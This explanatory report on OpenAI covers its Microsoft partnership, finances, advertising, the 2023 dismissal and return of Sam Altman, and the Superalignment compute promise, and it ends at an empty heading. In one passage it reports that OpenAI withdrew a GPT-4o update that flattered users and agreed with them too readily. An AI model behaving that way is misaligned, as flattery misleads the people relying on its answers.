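Microsoft needed OpenAI's products too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and took on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest again, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the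 more valuable business. Nadella therefore wanted Microsoft to have rights to OpenAI's technology and its staff to keep learning from it. Microsoft was also selling AI assistants under the name Copilot, which gave it a direct interest in new models.

Nadella also took an interest in when OpenAI released its products. In January 2023 he texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription. Altman hoped to have it ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was best. Altman already had a reason to hurry, because ChatGPT was out of capacity and users were having a bad experience. The texts show Altman consulting his largest investor about a launch, but they don't show that Nadella brought it forward. When the board dismissed Altman that November, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues.

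### Did the nonprofit keep control?

Nadella told the court that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). He said Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a young lab that no one else was willing to fund. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft's approval rights amounted to control, but the court did not have to settle the question because Musk had sued too late.

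Microsoft took a real financial risk. Wetter testified that it would have spent more than $100 billion on the partnership by June 2026, including its investments and the cost of building and running data centres. The Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* reports that much of this spending came before any revenue. By March 2025 Microsoft had earned only about $9.5 billion directly from the deal. OpenAI quickly got what it needed. Within six months of the 2019 agreement, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

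Without Microsoft, OpenAI could probably have found another cloud supplier in 2019, but an investor on the same scale would have been much harder to find. Amazon had supplied OpenAI's computing before Microsoft did, Google had taken the Dota 2 contract, and in 2018 Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". But selling a lab computing power is a much smaller commitment than giving it $1 billion. If that sum was 85% of the partnership's capital, all the other investors together had put in less than $180 million.

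Nadella also said the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Under cross-examination he acknowledged that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made. The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to run the business and, until 2025, to declare AGI without anyone else's agreement. If they had no staff of their own, they would have had to rely largely on the company's managers, who needed Microsoft's next investment, to tell them whether a deal with Microsoft served the mission.

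OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing has since eased. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on a single provider three years before and now used several. Microsoft earns a great deal from OpenAI as a customer, much as Hood expected. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox.

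## How did ChatGPT change what OpenAI depended on?

OpenAI began selling its first commercial product in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Developers could use a programming interface to send text from their own programs to GPT-3 over the internet, and OpenAI charged them by the amount of text. OpenAI said it was selling access instead of publishing the model because the income would help pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it.

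By March 2021 developers had built more than 300 applications on GPT-3, but most people never dealt with OpenAI directly. Fortune reported in January 2023 that the company expected revenue of less than $30 million for 2022 and spending of about $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff. Revenue covered roughly a twentieth of its costs, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft and its other investors for nearly all the rest.

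### The launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge on 30 November 2022. It called the chatbot a research preview and said it wanted to learn about its strengths and weaknesses from users. Hao and Warzel (2023) reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that managers were also motivated by hearing that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was not ready for release, so they added a chat window to an improved version of GPT-3 and launched it without first telling the board.

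OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million in five days. The low guesses were reasonable. Altman later said that developers had been able to use much the same model for about ten months, and none had built a popular chatbot with it. The guesses are also good evidence that OpenAI did not plan ChatGPT as the business it became. But if the report about Anthropic is right, competition was already influencing release dates before OpenAI had much revenue to protect.

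The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. On 1 February OpenAI introduced the paid subscription that Nadella had asked Altman about, at $20 a month. Google's managers had declared a "code red" in December over the threat to its search engine, and on 6 February Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine the next day. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March.

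### Users, revenue and losses

Most figures for OpenAI's sales are "annualised". *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) defines this as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI's own method is less clear. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines subscription income with a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products. The result is a forecast that assumes customers keep spending at their recent rate.

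| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million | $1.6 billion |
| Mid-2024 | 200 million | $3.4 billion |
| End of 2024 | 300 million | about $6 billion |
| End of 2025 | more than 800 million | $21.4 billion |
| February 2026 | 900 million | $25 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about $50 billion |
| November 2026 | not announced | about $50 billion |

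The user numbers are OpenAI's own. Most of the revenue figures come from leaks, including the first, which Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*. The early 2026 revenue figures are from Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI's workforce also grew, from about 375 people in January 2023 to about 770 that November, more than 1,700 in September 2024 and roughly 4,500 in March 2026.

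In September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a much higher revenue figure for OpenAI, approaching $70 billion a year. Nine days later the reported figure was $50 billion, although sales had not fallen. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to how sales through cloud companies are counted. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Because investors wanted to compare the two businesses, someone recalculated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, and the press reported the result without explaining how it was calculated.

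Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but the correction still alarmed investors. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day. Shares in Oracle, which has large computing contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%.

OpenAI has never earned enough to cover its costs. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.1 billion, according to The Daily Upside, and spent about $8 billion more cash than it took in. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue reached $10 billion and the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie (2026). Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, a figure that also appeared in the press.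 The adjusted loss did shrink relative to revenue, from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). At the rate expected for 2027, that would last about three years.

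### How growth came to require more growth

Unlike a typical software company, which can serve another customer at almost no cost, OpenAI has to run its models for every answer, and most users don't pay. It has more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), or about one for every twelve weekly users. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that running the models for users cost $8.4 billion in 2025, nearly two thirds of that year's revenue, and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. When more people use ChatGPT, computing costs rise immediately, but revenue rises only if enough of them or their employers subscribe.

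Data centres take years to build, so OpenAI has to order computing power long before it knows how many people will use it. The Decoder reported that by October 2025 it had agreements for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, about the output of 20 nuclear reactors. OpenAI's executives estimated the cost at $50 billion per gigawatt. The agreements included about $300 billion with Oracle and up to $22.4 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*. In November OpenAI added a deal with Amazon worth about $38 billion.

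In a November 2025 post quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (Bort, 2025), Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time.

Not all of these commitments were binding. The chipmaker Nvidia had announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which could use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Two months later Nvidia's finance chief said the companies had signed only a letter of intent (Roytburg, 2025). By February 2026 Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion instead, and OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). The figure rose to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn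 for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). These plans cover fewer years than Altman's $1.4 trillion, so the lower totals do not necessarily mean that OpenAI had cut its commitments.

Customers will not cover these costs for years. OpenAI forecasts that it will spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. It therefore needs larger funding rounds:

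| Date | Money raised or sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $40 billion raised | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion of shares sold by staff, so no new money for OpenAI | $500 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion raised | $852 billion |
| September 2026 | $30 billion sought | at least $1.4 trillion |
| Late 2026 | $20 billion sought, of which OpenAI had secured $11 billion by November | $1.25 trillion |

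The 2025 figures are from *OpenAI Revenue, Valuation, and Funding in 2026*. The last two rows combine The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) with The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

OpenAI's March 2026 valuation was 34 times its annualised revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect sales to grow enormously, and The Next Web noted that the price depended on OpenAI's target of $280 billion in revenue by 2030. Revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 85% a year for five years to reach that target.

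New models are one of the main ways to meet such forecasts. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI told investors in August 2026 that growth had accelerated after it released the GPT-5.6 models in July. When customers disliked GPT-6.2 that autumn, revenue stopped growing and ended November about 20% below the company's internal expectations. The two releases suggest that sales now depend heavily on how customers receive the latest model, but prices and competition changed too. OpenAI cut the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80%, and Google released a popular competitor in November. Weak November sales can't fully explain OpenAI's trouble raising money, because it had already reduced its valuation target in October, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue*.

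A good release attracts more users, who need more computing power, so OpenAI has to raise money again. Its suppliers also depend on this growth. By November 2025 they had borrowed about $96 billion (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*), and they would struggle to repay it if OpenAI stopped buying.

Friar, the finance chief, has defended the spending by arguing that computing power brings in revenue. *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* reports that both roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, with capacity growing from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9 and annualised revenue from $6 billion to more than $20 billion. But that doesn't show that the extra capacity caused the extra sales, because OpenAI also buys computers in response to demand. A gigawatt costs about $50 billion to provide. If the pattern holds, each one brings in a little over $10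 billion a year, so revenue would take almost five years to match that cost, before paying for staff and other expenses.

OpenAI could have slowed this cycle by limiting free use or ordering less capacity. In 2026, after the company missed its first-quarter revenue target, The Decoder reported tension between Friar and Altman over the spending commitments. Altman had said in October 2025 that becoming profitable was not among his top ten concerns.

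OpenAI needed outside money for computing long before it had customers, but its early investors had few ways to judge its progress. After 2022 they could compare its users and sales with its forecasts every quarter.

### The "code red" memo

In a memo to employees on 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. He wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. Those responsible would hold a daily call, and he encouraged employees to move temporarily to the teams doing this work.

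To make room for it, Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a feature that writes each user a personal briefing. His main concern was Google. Its Gemini 3 model, released two weeks earlier, had beaten OpenAI's models on many standard tests, and the Gemini app had grown to 650 million monthly users. ChatGPT was also about to miss OpenAI's goal of a billion weekly users by the end of the year.

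Altman was delaying a new source of income to keep users. This fits a company whose funding depends on forecasts of growth, rather than one that simply chases the nearest revenue. Advertising would have brought in little at first, while losing users to Google would have weakened the case for every later funding round.

Some employees wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, but executives overruled them, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released it on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped concentrate resources but that the model had been in development for many months. That is plausible, since ten days is too short to build a new model, but the memo may still have brought the release date forward. Altman said on launch day that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared, and that he expected the code red to end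 by January.

The Journal also reported that the memo called for "better use of user signals", which means training models on the answers people prefer. OpenAI had already seen the risk in this in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### Advertising

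Altman postponed advertising only briefly. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the United States, and on 9 February it began showing them to adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription. In 2024 Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling" and described adverts as a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

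Altman explained the adverts by saying that many people wanted to use a lot of AI without paying for it. OpenAI promised to label the adverts, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said that advertisers would not see users' conversations, and that it would not show adverts to anyone under 18 or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

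Anthropic mocked the idea of adverts in chatbots with Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots interrupted personal advice to promote products. Altman called the commercials dishonest, because OpenAI had ruled out adverts of that kind, and said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so it can do without advertising more easily than OpenAI, which has a billion users, most of whom don't pay.

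Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in The New York Times. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and that adverts could help pay for it. She expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's rules, but worried that once the company depended on the income, it would have strong reasons to weaken those rules, as she believed Facebook had weakened its early promises on privacy. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, which would make the information unusually valuable to advertisers.

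Hitzig's argument is a prediction, which the launch of the adverts could not prove right or wrong. OpenAI's promises cover what advertisers can see and influence, but they don't remove the incentive to keep people talking longer. Before February, each extra conversation with a free user only added to OpenAI's costs, and now it can also bring in money.

OpenAI still earns little from advertising. In August 2026 it said that adverts were bringing in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the annualised revenue it reported a month later. At that rate, a year of advertising would cover about eight days of the cash OpenAI expected to use in 2026. Google sells more than $80 billion of advertising every quarter. OpenAI told Forlini in December that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly".

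## Why could the board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman stick?

The nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

The board had six members at the start of that month. Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) said none of the three held equity in the company.

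The board had recently shrunk. Reid Hoffman left in March 2023 because of possible conflicts with his investments, and others left for their own reasons. Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until the departures left a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam".

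### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field describes the document in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

The board announced the decision on Friday. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made its job harder. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. Microsoft heard the news about a minute before the public did, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law article on AI companies by Fan and Nguyen (2025).

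By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and the press reported that the directors wanted him back. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, with Anthropic's leaders taking over OpenAI. He was very unhappy about this. The other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. A merger would probably have needed Microsoft's approval too.

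At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in this case. OpenAI's directors could make her argument because they ran a charity with a duty to humanity, whereas directors of an ordinary company could hardly have made it to shareholders. But it was unlikely to win over OpenAI's employees.

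Murati tried to rehire Altman, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. They said in a statement that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. Early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in control of AGI.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI.

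More than 500 people had signed the letter when it first circulated. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 signatures by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time that day. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, which left three directors holding out.

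The directors gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman were back in their jobs on Wednesday 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter whom the employees had suggested, became chairman of the new three-member board. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. Neither Altman nor Brockman received a seat.

### What the directors objected to

The directors explained very little at the time. Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, and several of those involved testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Toner told the court that a "pattern of behavior" had led to the dismissal, rather than any single act, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial for The Verge.

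One of her examples was the launch of ChatGPT, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of warning. OpenAI's managers had expected few people to use the chatbot, so they may not have thought the launch worth the board's time. Still, the directors had no say in the release that turned OpenAI from a research lab into a consumer business.

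Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. This was serious because OpenAI's voting rules worked only if the board knew which directors had financial stakes. Zilis similarly worried about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear-energy company that had no product and counted both Altman and Brockman as investors.

The complaint closest to the nonprofit's purpose was about safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

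Murati gave an example under oath. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, Altman told her that the legal department had said the model did not need to go before the internal safety board that reviewed new models. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

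Sutskever included the episode in a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman misreported the legal advice, but it does not establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the review.

The rest of the memo was mostly about management. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote, for instance, that Altman had told him and another research leader conflicting things about how the company would be run. Dario Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic, had earlier demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand.

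Murati had written to Altman about similar problems in September 2022. She said that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that managers kept changing priorities. She testified that her main worry was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

In an interview quoted by Gizmodo, Toner said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and that after years of this all four directors decided they could no longer believe him. By October 2023 they were seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. That month Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board, which he had discussed with Altman. A few weeks later he and Toner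 both signed Altman's dismissal, so it is hard to describe the four as a settled faction.

### Altman's answers and the law firm's review

Altman testified in May 2026 that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", California Insider reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

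Altman was more specific about the Startup Fund. He said he had held it only temporarily, because he was the one executive without equity in OpenAI and giving it to anyone else would have had adverse consequences. He also said he had never received any money from it, as Lopatto noted during the trial. Even if all this is true, it doesn't explain why he would keep the arrangement from the board, as Toner had complained he did.

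After Altman returned, OpenAI commissioned an outside review. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately in November, had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had hurried, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.

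The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Taylor cited this conclusion in 2024 when he responded to Toner's interview.

The finding and Toner's complaint about safety processes can both be true, although they seem to conflict. She claimed that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them and so could not judge whether any product was dangerous, not that a particular product was. A lawyer could reasonably call this a problem of trust, but trust and safety were closely connected for a board whose job was to make sure AGI was safe.

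Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their conclusions, because OpenAI did not publish a full report. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found in 2026 that the investigation had not produced a written report at all. Zilis testified that this lack of openness troubled her more than anything else about the affair. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But Taylor and Summers had both joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, which made it awkward for them to supervise an inquiry into his removal.

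The jury at the trial heard hours of testimony about the dismissal but did not have to rule on it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

### Legal power and practical power

The directors could legally have kept Shear in charge and let the employees leave, but OpenAI would then have had almost nobody to build or run its models.

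Employees had a financial reason to prevent the company's collapse, which could have made their profit units worthless. Leaving for Microsoft would also have put that money at risk. Signing the letter was much less risky, because if nearly everyone signed, the directors would probably give in and nobody would have to resign. When OpenAI announced the new board, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

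Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees could expect to continue their work with the same colleagues and managers. Microsoft's computers and licences also put it in a better position than any other company to carry on without the nonprofit. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which terrified her because she took it to mean complete control.

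Nadella also took part in deciding who would govern OpenAI next, although Microsoft had no seat or vote on the nonprofit's board. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new board, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal would not work. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only just before the public did, which suggests that it took advantage of a crisis it had not expected, although Musk alleged that it had helped engineer a "coup".

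The directors might have held on to more of the staff by telling employees what they knew. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations, PYMNTS reported. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, promised to investigate how they had dismissed Altman and said the process had seriously damaged trust.

The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to stop it. Toner said he would have done everything in his power to undermine them, according to *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Their fear was reasonable if they were right about Altman, but secrecy also prevented them from preparing the staff, Microsoft or most of the executives,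 all of whom they needed on Monday.

The directors had counted on Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo. Toner complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own evidence had influenced the decision. Murati told the directors she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could make the decision seem legitimate. Toner thought Murati's support would have done so. She said Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realize that her own choice would decide it.

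Murati explained her change of position differently. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She stood by her criticisms of Altman, which she described as "completely management related". She could have thought, without contradiction, that Altman managed badly and that removing him this way would destroy the company.

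### Profit, trust or loyalty?

Many accounts treat the week as a victory of commercial interests over OpenAI's mission. Fan and Nguyen argue that investors and employees forced Altman's return because they feared instability, and that this showed business pressure could override safety concerns. Board Agenda also attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft and other shareholders. It cites the legal scholar Tallarita, who concluded that governments would have to take responsibility for AI safety because corporate governance alone could not ensure it.

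Microsoft's job offer, Nadella's part in the negotiations and the employees' stakes are strong evidence that commercial dependence helped reverse the decision. There is less evidence that a dispute about profit caused the dismissal. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI, and that the disagreement came to a head at OpenAI's first developer conference that November, as Fortune (2023) reported. But Sutskever's memo, Murati's testimony and the WilmerHale findings all concern Altman's honesty and management.

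Murati complained in 2022 that Altman thought it "didn't matter how we got to" the $100 million revenue target. The rush for revenue seems to have been one cause of the disorder that she and Sutskever later described to the directors.

A less flattering account for the directors is that they had a serious complaint and handled it badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. In his memo he repeated claims from Murati that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator and Brockman essentially fired from Stripe. He did not check either claim with the people who would have known. When lawyers asked why he had not spoken to the witnesses he named, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

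Fan and Nguyen also question the directors' independence. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fan and Nguyen link Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, to Anthropic, and the reported merger talks make their concern harder to dismiss. But D'Angelo had a business conflict too, because Quora was developing a chatbot platform called Poe, and he was the only director who kept his seat.

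The directors may have been right about Altman even though their process was poor. Murati confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo story from her own knowledge in 2026, and Toner and Zilis both testified that the board had no warning of ChatGPT. With a slower inquiry, the board could have shown employees this evidence before they had to choose a side, but Altman would also have had time to organise against the directors, as they feared.

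The best evidence of staff loyalty is the letter. Taylor later said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Hundreds also posted messages of support, many repeating that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that at least one director had badly misjudged them.

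Employees could have signed the letter because they admired Altman, because they wanted to protect their jobs and stakes, or because almost all their colleagues had signed, so the number of signatures does not measure affection for him. Sutskever signed even though he had written that Altman was a liar. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, although his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. His case suggests that someone could sign out of fear for OpenAI's survival rather than loyalty to Altman or concern about money.

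The evidence best fits the view that the directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted him, and that the dismissal was reversed because OpenAI depended on its staff, Microsoft and investors. The directors' silence weakened their position by giving employees no good reason to accept the decision. A better-prepared board, with Murati and Sutskever publicly behind it, might have kept enough of the staff to survive. It would still have needed Microsoft's computers and investors' money, so it would have had to convince Nadella that OpenAI could prosper without Altman.

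### The board that followed

| Date | Voting directors |
|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| 17 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| Late November 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |
| August 2024 | The same seven, with Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter |

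Microsoft also gained a non-voting board observer. Molo pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old directors and vetting the new ones with Nadella's approval. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker described the later board as filled with Altman's allies. His influence over the choice of directors is a good reason to doubt they would dismiss him, but it doesn't mean they would approve whatever he proposed.

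The new directors had more experience running large organisations. Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart before taking charge of OpenAI's products. The board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on the mission. These changes addressed some of the old board's weaknesses, particularly its dependence on a few executives for information.

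When Toner and McCauley left, the board lost two of the people most concerned with the long-term risks of AI. For nine months, none of the new directors was an AI safety researcher. Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024 and brought expertise in cybersecurity. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, joined in August, four months before OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

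## Did safety research get the resources it was promised?

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about safety research. It set up a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who headed OpenAI's work on alignment, or making AI do what people intend. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that such systems could arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no way to stop one from "going rogue". They hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years.

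The plan depended on computing power. The team would first build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast numbers of chips so that it could do much of the work. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike said on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

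### What the 20% covered

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. If OpenAI had secured no more by July 2023 than the 0.6 gigawatts it had in 2024, the promised amount would be at most 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6% of its 2025 capacity.

OpenAI also promised the computing power to work on the problem, rather than to the Superalignment team itself. It called the team its main bet but expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted computing power used by other groups toward the promise.

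Nor was it clear how OpenAI would spread the computing over the four years. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained this to the team. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the promise | First year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 80 units |
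| 5% every year | 5 units | 20 units |
| 1–2% for three years, then the rest | 1–2 units | 20 units |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the researchers almost nothing in their first year and still been on schedule.

### Refused requests

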